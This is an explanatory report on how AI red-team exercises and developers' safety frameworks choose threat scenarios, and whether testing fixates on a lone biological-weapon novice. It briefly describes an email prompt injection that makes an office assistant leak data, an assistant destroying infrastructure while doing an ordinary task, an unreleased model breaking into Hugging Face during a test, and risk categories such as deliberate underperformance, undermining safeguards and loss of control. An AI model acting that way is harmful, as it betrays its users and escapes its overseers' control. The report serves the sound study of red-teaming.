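# How AI red-team exercises choose threat scenarios, and whether they fixate on one

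## What a threat scenario is and what fixation would mean

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system cause or assist harm in order to find its weaknesses. AI developers, government institutes and outside contractors red-team models before release. The testers may be specialists in biology or computer security, members of the public paid by the hour, or language models that write attacks automatically. No exercise can test everything that might go wrong, so someone has to choose beforehand which attackers and harms to simulate, and that choice limits what the exercise can find.

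Official definitions of red-teaming give little guidance on choosing threat scenarios. The 2023 US executive order on AI describes it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), who quote the order in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, object that it doesn't specify which risks a red team should look for, who should take part or what resources they should have. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, similarly defines red-teaming in *What is Red Teaming?* as a structured process for finding harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure.

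Safety reports that cover red-teaming often include benchmarks too. A benchmark gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers, usually by machine. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes one with 322 questions on laboratory work with viruses, written by PhD-level virologists. Every model gets the same items, so scores are easy to compare, but the items can't change in response to a refusal. A red-teamer who meets a refusal rephrases the request, invents a pretext, or breaks the request into harmless-looking pieces. The distinction is less clear in practice, because some products sold as red-teaming tools simply run a stored list of attack prompts.

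A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this design from benchmarks and red-teaming because only random assignment supports a claim about cause. In one such study that Zhang reports, novices with access to several language models from 2025 answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search. A red team would not have measured this difference, because red-team exercises tend to end once harmful content appears on the screen and rarely check what the same person could have done with a search engine, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out.

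### From war games to language models

The term "red team" comes from military exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to a Prussian tabletop war game of 1812 and describes Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government, in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. The surprise attack on Israel in October 1973 prompted a related practice, arguing against one's own side's assumptions. The commission that investigated the failure found that national leaders had received only one intelligence assessment. According to The Jerusalem Post, its report led military intelligence to set up a Review Department, the "Ipcha Mistabra" unit, as an institutional devil's advocate. In a popular version of this history, if nine people in a room agree, the tenth must disagree.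 Kaplan's *How Israeli Intelligence Failures Led to a "Devil's Advocate" Role* presents this rule as fact. Majumdar and colleagues accept that the unit existed but call the "10th man" of the film *World War Z* somewhat fictionalised, so it seems safest to accept the unit but not the rule. Despite the unit, Israeli intelligence still had no effective process for questioning its assumptions in 2023, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*.

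The United States also tried to set up a devil's advocate for its intelligence agencies after 1973. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War*, describes this largely forgotten effort and credits the proposal to William Colby, then head of the CIA. After the attacks of September 2001 the Pentagon created formal red-team units, and the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* included a section on "alternative analysis". Computer security had meanwhile adopted the term "red team" for simulated break-ins, and AI took it largely from there. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red-teaming for AI and listed, among its open questions, how attackers' skills should inform the threat model. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually 41 of them, to red-team GPT-4, and Microsoft's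 own specialists red-teamed the same model that autumn. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice lost something along the way, because military red teams questioned the plan and the assumptions behind it, whereas AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model.

### The parts of a scenario

A threat scenario is a test case that specifies who is acting, what skill and resources they have, what harm they aim to cause, and what access they have to the model. Practitioners more often use the term "threat model", which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines as a description of the AI system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise. The threat model determines which tests are allowed and which outputs count as harmful.

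One of CSET's examples is an office assistant, a language model that can read and send a company's email and look up its private data. An outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and leaks company data. CSET contrasts this with the risk that the same assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own, although its users mean no harm. That is a failure scenario, in which the model itself is the actor. The table breaks down both cases. CSET only outlines them, so the resources and most of the right-hand column are illustrative.

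| Element | Misuse scenario | Failure scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An outside attacker | The assistant; its users are benign |
| Skill | Some knowledge of how the assistant works | The model's own ability to write code and run systems |
| Resources | An email account and a few days | The tools, permissions and running time it has from the company |
| Access | Any email the assistant will read | Commands on the company's servers |
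| Goal | To obtain private data | To finish an ordinary task, such as freeing storage space |
| Harm | The data becomes public or serves an attack on the company | The company loses systems it depends on |

The two columns need different tests. For the misuse scenario, a tester imitates the attacker by writing emails. The failure scenario has no attacker, so the tester sets up a task, a set of permissions and perhaps an obstacle, then watches what the model does. A tool that only plants hidden instructions in emails will find nothing in the right-hand column. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction at a larger scale, listing cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions.

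Zhang replaces the vague terms "skill" and "resources" with six attributes of the actor. Two of them cover what the actor knows, which includes technical sophistication with AI and prior knowledge of the harmful field. An actor can have one without the other, since a trained virologist may be able to do no more with a model than type questions into it. The other four are organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers, so that money runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million and time from less than a day to more than six months. The tiers combine into 12,500 different actors, before counting different harms. Many of the combinations are implausible, but some less obvious ones are plausible, such as Zhang's example of a small extremist cell with little money or equipment, good knowledge of its subject and plenty of time.

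Such details change the test. Some evaluations count a success if any one of five attempts works, others if any one of a hundred does, and Zhang asks which of these matches the time and money the imagined actor has. A description like "well-resourced" is too vague to settle this. RAND's work on the theft of AI models gives a more usable description of one of its attacker tiers, a single person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment.

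### Three levels of choice

A developer or institute first picks the harms its programme will test for, say biological weapons and cyberattacks but not fraud. For each harm, someone then writes one or more scenarios that specify the actor and the access. Within a scenario, testers choose their attacks, including the wording, the pretext, the language and the number of turns in the conversation. The question bank that Feffer and colleagues propose for planning an exercise covers all three levels of choice. It includes questions about why the team ranked one vulnerability above others, whether the testers' resources realistically mirror the adversary's, and what methods testers may use.

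Earlier choices in an exercise constrain later ones. CSET illustrates this with a bank that hires people to break into its vault. The bank gives them lockpicks and rope if it is worried about burglars, or personnel files if it is worried about someone talking an employee into opening the door. Lockpicks would only make that person look suspicious. A team given lockpicks may try every lock and never find out that employees will let anyone in.

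A narrow choice of scenarios is a separate finding from a narrow range of attacks within a scenario. One programme may have a broad list of scenarios but test each with the same familiar attack. Another may have inventive testers but assign them all to a single scenario. More inventive testers would help the first programme but would not broaden the second's choice of scenarios.

### A grid of actors and harms

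A small grid with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose a programme has made 10,000 attempts on a model, all in the role of a lone novice who wants a biological weapon.

| Actor | Biological weapon | Attack on a power grid | Mass fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Skilled group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State programme | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each cell is a threat pairing, a combination of two scenario elements, here an actor and a harm. One can draw a similar grid within a single scenario, with attack methods down the side and target behaviours along the top. If the 10,000 attempts include role-play, coded text, long conversations and forty languages, the testing is varied within its cell, but the programme has still tested only one cell of twelve.

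*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) uses "coverage" to mean a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", which is an aim rather than a quantity. A more workable definition is the share of relevant scenarios, or of the ways to attack within a scenario, that testing has tried. In the example, coverage is about 8% by the first measure but could be high by the second. The figure also depends on how the grid is drawn. Splitting "biological weapon" into five different agents would add columns and lower the coverage even if the tests stayed the same. Any numerical measure of concentration has the same weakness. Some empty cells also don't matter, because the combinations they represent are too far-fetched to be worth testing.

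Red-team reports usually give the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge, human or machine, marks as having produced the harmful behaviour. If 300 of the 10,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 3%. That rate describes one cell under one collection of attacks and gives no information about the other eleven cells. It may not be comparable with another team's 3% for the same cell, either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things or rest on poor measurements. A large number of attempts also doesn't show that an exercise covered many kinds of harm. The Frontier Model Forum reports that in an early automated exercise on Google DeepMind's Gopher model, a second language model and its variants produced roughly 500,000 opening questions to search for a single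 kind of harm, offensive replies.

### When concentration is justified

The programme in the grid has not necessarily done anything wrong. If a lone novice with a biological weapon is both the most likely and the most destructive case on the list, it may deserve most of the effort. Teams that test computer networks also choose to concentrate on certain attacks. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) explains that the range of possible attacks is too wide, and red-teaming too expensive, to test them all, so these teams model the goals, resources and habits of particular attackers and test what those attackers would probably exploit. The paper criticises AI red teams for seldom doing this modelling, which means they often lack a reason for concentrating where they do.

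Fixation is concentration of testing on one threat pairing beyond what its estimated risk or the value of further tests justifies. Estimated risk is how probable and how severe the harm is. The value of further tests is easier to see with an example. Suppose a team makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If the model fails at a rate of *p* per attempt, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the model never fails, a clean record is certain. The record therefore favours "never fails" over "fails at rate *p*" by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*)^*n*. With a thousand attempts and a failure rate of one in a hundred, the factor is about 23,000, and a second thousand attempts would be close to a waste of money. With a failure rate of one in 100,000, the factor is only 1.01, so the team has learned almost nothing from a thousand attempts and would need about a million to reach the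 same confidence as in the first case.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out this boundary in general form and compares eight existing sets of tests with it. The sets are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. So the number of tests in one cell can be too high or far too low, depending on how rare the failure is. For very rare failures, repeating the same kind of attempt is a poor plan at any realistic budget. Kaur shows that a test's value as evidence depends on how much its result would differ between a safe model and a dangerous one, and a high attack success rate does not guarantee such a difference.

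An outsider would need a programme's risk estimates to call it fixated, and these are hard to get. Amazon's frontier safety framework, its published policy on severe risks, sets a threshold at "material uplift" to a non-expert. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policy at 25% on whether its thresholds are quantitative, partly because it never specifies how much uplift is material. Without such figures, an outsider can't tell from the test record whether a team ranked its risks carefully or just repeated what it did last year. It would help if the team had written down, before testing began, its answer to Feffer and colleagues' question about why one vulnerability came before the others.

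## How developers and governments select scenarios

A developer's frontier safety framework is the closest thing to a public record of why it tests for one risk before another. Twelve developers have published one since a 2024 summit in Seoul, where AI companies promised to do so. A framework determines which harms a programme will test for, and a few also sketch scenarios. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI developers manage risk, found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that nine of the twelve cover two to four areas of risk, and that most don't explain why they chose those areas over others. OpenAI is one of the few developers that publish criteria for including a risk in their frameworks.

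### OpenAI's five criteria

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first assess broadly which capabilities of new models could lead to severe harm. They use internal research and, where they think it appropriate, advice from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. A capability then becomes a "Tracked Category", which OpenAI measures for each release that the framework covers, if the risk meets five criteria:

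- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt a test that closely tracks the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: the same kind of attacker could not have done it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
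- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure would undo it.

A risk has to meet all five criteria, so a severe and probable harm stays off the list if nobody can measure it yet. The three categories that qualified in April 2025 were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI placed five other capabilities in a lower tier called "Research Categories": long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, autonomous replication, the undermining of safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these capabilities, but not to measure them in every release.

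OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews and approves a threat model for each tracked category. The threat model sets two thresholds, which in biology and chemistry specify the actor. An AI model reaches "High" if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention. OpenAI's policy therefore pairs a novice with a known threat before testers make any choices.

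OpenAI first runs every covered model through automated tests with thresholds it set in advance. If the model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can request "deep dives", which include expert red-teaming and are meant to validate the automated results. This order suggests that a scenario with no automated test would seldom reach a red team by this route, though OpenAI also runs red-team campaigns with wider aims.

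The same revision removed persuasion from the list. OpenAI argued that many of the dangers of persuasion need society-wide solutions, and that the category doesn't fit the criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that society also has to respond but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI. He points out that the framework's first version set a critical threshold for content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act.

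These criteria are still in force, although OpenAI has announced that it will replace the document. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had concluded that the document, dating mostly from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Its Astra model had come close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, still used the existing framework to classify Astra as Critical.

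### Starting from a catastrophe or from a capability

OpenAI says its five criteria were partly inspired by Meta's framework. According to SaferAI, Meta starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes. For each outcome, Meta maps the causal pathways to it, writes threat scenarios, and then names the capabilities that would enable them. One outcome is the fully automated compromise of a company network that follows best security practice. In the matching scenario, an attacker's system gets into the network, finds sensitive data, gains higher privileges, moves from machine to machine, and then steals the data or demands a ransom. It does this much faster or more cheaply than criminals could buy the same service. The enabling capability, which testers can measure, is reliably completing complex hacking exercises at a professional's level.

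Meta's outcomes also include widespread economic damage through fraud and scams, whereas OpenAI has no tracked category for fraud. The two developers use much the same criteria, so the criteria evidently leave a good deal to judgement. Meta's framework also adds its own condition, committing the company to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. A danger that rival models already pose may therefore not count.

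Google DeepMind organises its framework around capability levels in particular fields. It is the only one of the twelve developers to cover all four fields on SaferAI's checklist: CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. It also has levels for instrumental reasoning, to address the risk that a model might escape control. But it calls its misalignment levels exploratory and attaches no criteria for acceptable risk to them, so less depends on the results of scenarios in which the model itself is the actor.

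Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, set capability thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI that carries out AI research, and kept cyberattacks under investigation. SaferAI singles out the policy's unusual promise that, for models that need comprehensive testing, Anthropic would show convincingly that it had identified the threat models that matter most, judged by likelihood and consequences. A team that kept this promise would have to defend its choice of scenarios as well as its results. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, so version 2.2 is evidence of how the company used to choose scenarios.

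### From a category to an exercise

A framework category is too broad to give to a tester. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI turns a category into an exercise with outside experts. Staff first model the threats, looking at where early tests suggest new capabilities, where earlier models broke content rules, and how people will probably use the product. Ideally, they then write a hypothesis for each area that answers "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" They recruit testers who match the priorities, decide which version of the model the testers will get, and provide an interface and instructions. Afterwards, they turn the findings into data for further tests.

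Internal teams generally choose the first areas to test, because they know the model and have seen the early results. Outside experts can then refine these areas or add to them. The priorities change with the product, at least when the products are very different. Those for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour, while those for DALL-E 3, which produces images, were misinformation and bias.

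The kind of access testers have to the model further narrows their choice of scenarios. A version without safeguards is suited to finding out what the model can do and looking for unfamiliar risks, but the results may be out of date by release. Testers looking for ways around the safeguards are better served by a version that has them. The interface also matters, because API access lets a tester run thousands of variations, while the consumer product is closer to what an ordinary user would encounter. OpenAI gives some testers open-ended instructions and others fixed domains and threat models.

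Microsoft's red team starts with a product and the damage it could do. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) break each case into five parts: the system, the actor, the tactics and techniques, the weakness these exploit, and the impact. They recommend starting with the impact and working backwards to the paths an adversary could take, because a team that starts with an attack method is less likely to find something that matters outside the laboratory. To anticipate impacts, they consider what the system can do and where people will use it. Testing a small model with instructions in an encoding it can't read would waste effort. A language model deserves more attention when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.

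The actor in this scheme may be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The scheme also sets no minimum number of deaths, so it includes harms that OpenAI's framework excludes. In one operation, the team got a language model to take on a scammer's objective, gave it persuasion techniques, and connected it to software that turned its text into natural speech and the victim's speech into text. The result was an automated telephone-style scam. This proof of concept doesn't establish how many people such a system would deceive, but it shows that a team can build a concrete threat scenario around persuasion before release.

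### What law and official remits decide in advance

The EU AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Every signatory must assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, work out which of these the model could cause, and write scenarios for the risks they identify. The Code leaves the actors and details of the scenarios to the developer.

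California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore seems to exclude cyberattacks in which a criminal directs the model step by step.

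In May 2026, OpenAI responded to both sets of rules with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, but the two lists differ.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy | Compliance with the EU Code and SB 53 |
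| Scale of severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
| Main categories | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research category | Part of CBRN, with threat models still in development |
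| Persuasion or manipulation | Left out | Included, without defined risk tiers |

OpenAI returned manipulation to its list with the legal framework, but the change has so far had little effect on testing. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories, but describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. It also thinks that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand. The document lists exactly the four risks that the Code names, so any search OpenAI made for further risks added none to the public list.

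Governments also tell their AI institutes which risks to prioritise. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it directed the institute towards serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to prioritise demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. Both institutes are therefore most likely to offer a second opinion on risks that developers already test. The British list differs most clearly from developers' usual lists by including fraud and child sexual abuse.

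### What twelve frameworks promise

SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which it derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. A score of 10% means the document barely acknowledges the criterion. The median score was 16% for risk identification, the part that concerns the choice of scenarios. OpenAI scored highest at 32%, while Cohere, Naver and Microsoft each scored 7%. A developer that combined the best provision from the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 47%, so the immaturity of the field can't be the only reason for the low median.

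The twelve developers scored worst on commitments to find risks that nobody has yet listed, all scoring between 0 and 10%. Amazon and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, suggest that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve describes a process for discovering them. No developer clearly commits to updating its risk models with red-team findings, and no score for this exceeds 10% either. A red team could therefore find an unexpected harm and have no written procedure for getting the company to change its scenarios. Ten of the twelve also do little to track changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more capable or dangerous help from a model becoming cheaper.

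Detailed scenarios are rare as well. Meta scored 41% on risk modelling, xAI scored 31%, and the other ten scored between 4% and 29%. xAI lists five concrete steps in designing a biological or chemical weapon with AI assistance, which SaferAI considers the best published example. No framework gives probability and severity scores for its risk models. Cohere rates harms from low to very high on both scales, and NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but neither connects these ratings to particular scenarios, so neither can use them to justify running more tests on one threat pairing than another.

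SaferAI rated written commitments, and practice may be better or worse. Microsoft scored 7% but has a red team with a detailed method for choosing scenarios. SaferAI notes that Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it, because the practice doesn't appear in Anthropic's framework. OpenAI names the discovery of new risks as a purpose of its external campaigns, and Ahmad and colleagues give an example in which testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. xAI, by contrast, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

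Some of the scores are based on texts that are now superseded or incomplete. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, not version 3. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has not changed since SaferAI assessed it, but the company has added the Frontier Governance Framework and begun the rewrite.

### Why the lists stay short

Several institutional pressures could limit testing to a few familiar scenarios. In some cases, a developer has stated in writing that it made a choice because of the pressure. In others, only the practice is documented, and its narrowing effect on testing is an inference.

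The influence of legal categories is mostly inferred, and in OpenAI's case the documented effect is broader coverage, since its compliance framework includes manipulation and its own policy does not. Law might still narrow testing if developers treated the four named risks as all they had to cover. Penalties might also discourage broad promises. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, and it is hard for a developer to prove that it has kept a pledge to look for unknown risks. SaferAI accepts that detailed commitments may create liability, but it gives no example of a developer dropping one for that reason. Fixed legal categories also have benefits, since they bind companies that would rather leave a risk out, and a regulator can check each company against the same list.

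The best-documented cause is measurability, because OpenAI requires it of the risk categories it tracks. OpenAI made long-range autonomy a research category instead because it considered the threat models too immature for the scrutiny that tracked categories receive. Cohere likewise rejects autonomy and self-replication as categories because studies of them have limited "methodological maturity". Both companies have a point, since a threshold that triggers safeguards is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. SaferAI marks frameworks down for this kind of vagueness. But a risk that is hard to measure is not necessarily small, and a programme that admits only measurable risks will tend to leave out new ones, which have no established test. OpenAI's research tier is a reasonable compromise if categories move up from it, but the framework sets no deadline for that.

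OpenAI also reuses tests. It runs its automated suite on every covered model and explains that more frequent releases require methods that scale. For most releases, it expects to reuse many safeguards with little new stress-testing. Ahmad and colleagues describe how manual red-team attacks can provide the starting examples for a larger automated set. Early findings therefore seem likely to have a lasting influence on later tests, though none of these documents measures it. Bullwinkel and colleagues identify the main weakness of reusing tests, that a benchmark can only measure notions of harm that existed when someone wrote it. There is still a good argument for repeating tests. If a developer changes both the model and the test, it can't tell which caused a different score, and a pass mark chosen before the test is harder to adjust after a disappointing result.

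A shortage of experts may narrow the scenarios, but this is harder to establish. OpenAI recruits experts to match its priorities, then relies on them to extend those priorities from their own expertise. If the priorities are biology and cybersecurity, most suggestions will presumably come from biologists and security specialists. OpenAI also has outsiders stress-test its safeguards only when high-quality testers are available, which favours subjects that already have such testers. Stable categories help with the shortage because they give specialists a reason to build up skills and equipment over several years. Specialists are needed because a general red-teamer can see that a model has produced a laboratory protocol but usually can't judge whether it would work.

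Cost has a documented effect on how developers test, but its effect on which scenarios they choose is less certain. Microsoft's red team found that fully manual testing had become impractical as the number of products and the range of risks grew, so it built an automated tool, PyRIT. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the tool broadened their coverage of the risks. At OpenAI, expensive work such as laboratory studies and expert red-teaming comes after cheap tests and depends partly on their results. This saves money if the cheap tests are good proxies for the harm, but if they aren't, the expensive work may focus on the wrong risks. A limited budget is also a fair reason to concentrate on fewer scenarios, since finding a rare failure takes many attempts.

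A lack of classified information most clearly affects the testing of nuclear and radiological weapons scenarios. OpenAI moved this category to the research tier because, it said, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical obstacles, including access to fissile material. It did not base the move on a finding that the harm would be small, and it judges nuclear risks substantially more severe than radiological ones. Severity did decide the order within the biological and chemical category, where OpenAI tests biology first and uses the results as indicators for chemistry too. That choice bears on the wider dispute over how much attention biology should get. Leaving nuclear scenarios to officials with security clearance is defensible, because a company that wrote its test from public sources might pass a model without testing for the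 knowledge a weapon-builder lacks. OpenAI still checks whether its models refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, which tests the safeguard but not how much the model could help if the safeguard failed.

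## Which actors, harms and model failures published tests cover

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a February 2026 essay for TIME, the security specialists Hersman and Nelson called AI testing "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model". They want more attention given to terrorist groups and states, and to chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread from person to person. If they are right, testing fixates on a pairing of one actor with one harm, but they give no counts. Published policies and tests support their complaint about the actor better than their complaint about the virus.

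### Actors in developers' policies

Zhang compiled every threat-actor description from the frontier safety frameworks of twelve developers as of April 2026. For CBRN weapons, eight of the twelve describe an actor in some detail, and most of them start near the bottom of the skill range. Amazon's actor is "a non-subject matter expert", OpenAI's is a novice, and G42's is an individual with introductory biology knowledge. Google DeepMind describes actors with low to medium resources. The other four developers, including Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, give only a label or nothing.

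Five of the eight go beyond beginners. Magic, Microsoft and OpenAI also mention experts, and Anthropic and Meta describe well-resourced groups. None of the CBRN descriptions that Zhang quotes mentions states, although Anthropic's phrase about strong actors outside "a credible governance regime" may well include them. Google DeepMind names state actors, but only for cyberattacks. At least one developer has considered states in practice: Zhang also quotes Anthropic's admission, from February 2026, that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

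The most usable description in the comparison is Magic's, of a cyberattacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. A tester could build an exercise from that, whereas most of the other policies leave terms such as "well-resourced" undefined. Radiological and nuclear actors are described in less detail than biological and chemical ones. Zhang adds that developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release models for anyone to download, have mostly published no such descriptions. These developers have more reason than most to think about attackers in advance, because they can't withdraw a model after release.

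### One lone actor and four kinds of weapon

The exercises themselves are better evidence than policies, which only set limits on testing. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, is one of the largest uplift studies for these weapons to date. In it, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans, with roughly equal numbers assigned to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. In the first three, the attacker was a lone "incel" (a man who identifies as involuntarily celibate) with $7,500 and the goal of causing at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, he was a black-market smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000, whose goal was to obtain and hand over nuclear material. Participants received a page or so on the attacker's life, motives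 and path to radicalisation.

Gupta and colleagues divided the participants into three groups. One had only ordinary internet tools, one had the model from the start, and one planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. The model counted as giving "material uplift" only if it improved a score by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for people starting from nothing and for people revising a plan.

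Only the radiological scenario met that standard, and the biological one showed the least uplift of the four. The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological cases, but in only 19% of biological cases. Amazon then added training data and filters to address the radiological weakness, and the model no longer crossed the threshold in a repeat test. If Amazon had tested only biology and assumed the result applied to the other scenarios, it would have missed the radiological weakness, the only problem this study confirmed.

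That result supports Hersman and Nelson's argument that viruses are a poor proxy for other weapons. Their description of the field doesn't fit every developer, though, since Amazon tested all four kinds of weapon. Gupta and colleagues tested only one unreleased model, with one scenario per weapon, so some of the difference between weapons may come from the particular scenarios. They also didn't test any of the plans in practice. A goal of 100 casualties is far below a pandemic, so the weak biological result is little evidence about the case that worries most developers.

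The study covers a narrow range of actors, as Hersman and Nelson would predict. Amazon's policy had already set the skill level at non-expert. The researchers added that the person worked alone, had a small budget and held an incel ideology, and they used this persona for three of the four weapons. They changed it for the nuclear case because they judged the ideology inconsistent with seeking nuclear weapons. That reason is sensible, but it doesn't explain why no scenario involved a group. The 527 participants provided variety within each scenario but didn't add any scenarios.

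### What the system cards list

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. On weapons, these reports focus more on biology than Amazon's study does. For *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research organisation Epoch AI examined the cards of eight developers in 2025. It counted ten biological evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It found none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, so half of the developers had then published no test of the scenario said to dominate the field.

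The complaint fits Anthropic better than any other developer. The CBRN chapter of its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1 lists only biological results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports five automated tests for chemical and biological weapons, and all five are biological. Three concern known weapons and people with a basic technical background. The other two concern new weapons and a well-resourced team, so Anthropic considers actors other than the lone novice. The company did no dedicated chemical red-teaming on Opus 5 and relied on monitoring and on filters that block the most dangerous chemical content. It also held no expert sessions on biology, because it already had a more capable model, Mythos 5.

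Anthropic's strongest models get wider testing. Two specialists in defence against chemical weapons red-teamed Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's card. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 included human expert tests of both biological and chemical risks, although the automated tests were still all biological. Neither 2026 card lists a radiological or nuclear test in its contents, though governments may run such tests in secret. Amazon's radiological finding makes it harder to justify the omission by arguing that a problem would appear first in biology, although the finding doesn't transfer to another company's model.

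The same cards cover much more than weapons. The Opus 5 card has sections on cyberattacks, child safety, self-harm, elections, influence campaigns and hidden instructions that hijack an agent. Hersman and Nelson's charge makes sense as a claim about tests for mass-casualty weapons, but it would be wrong as a description of everything a large developer tests.

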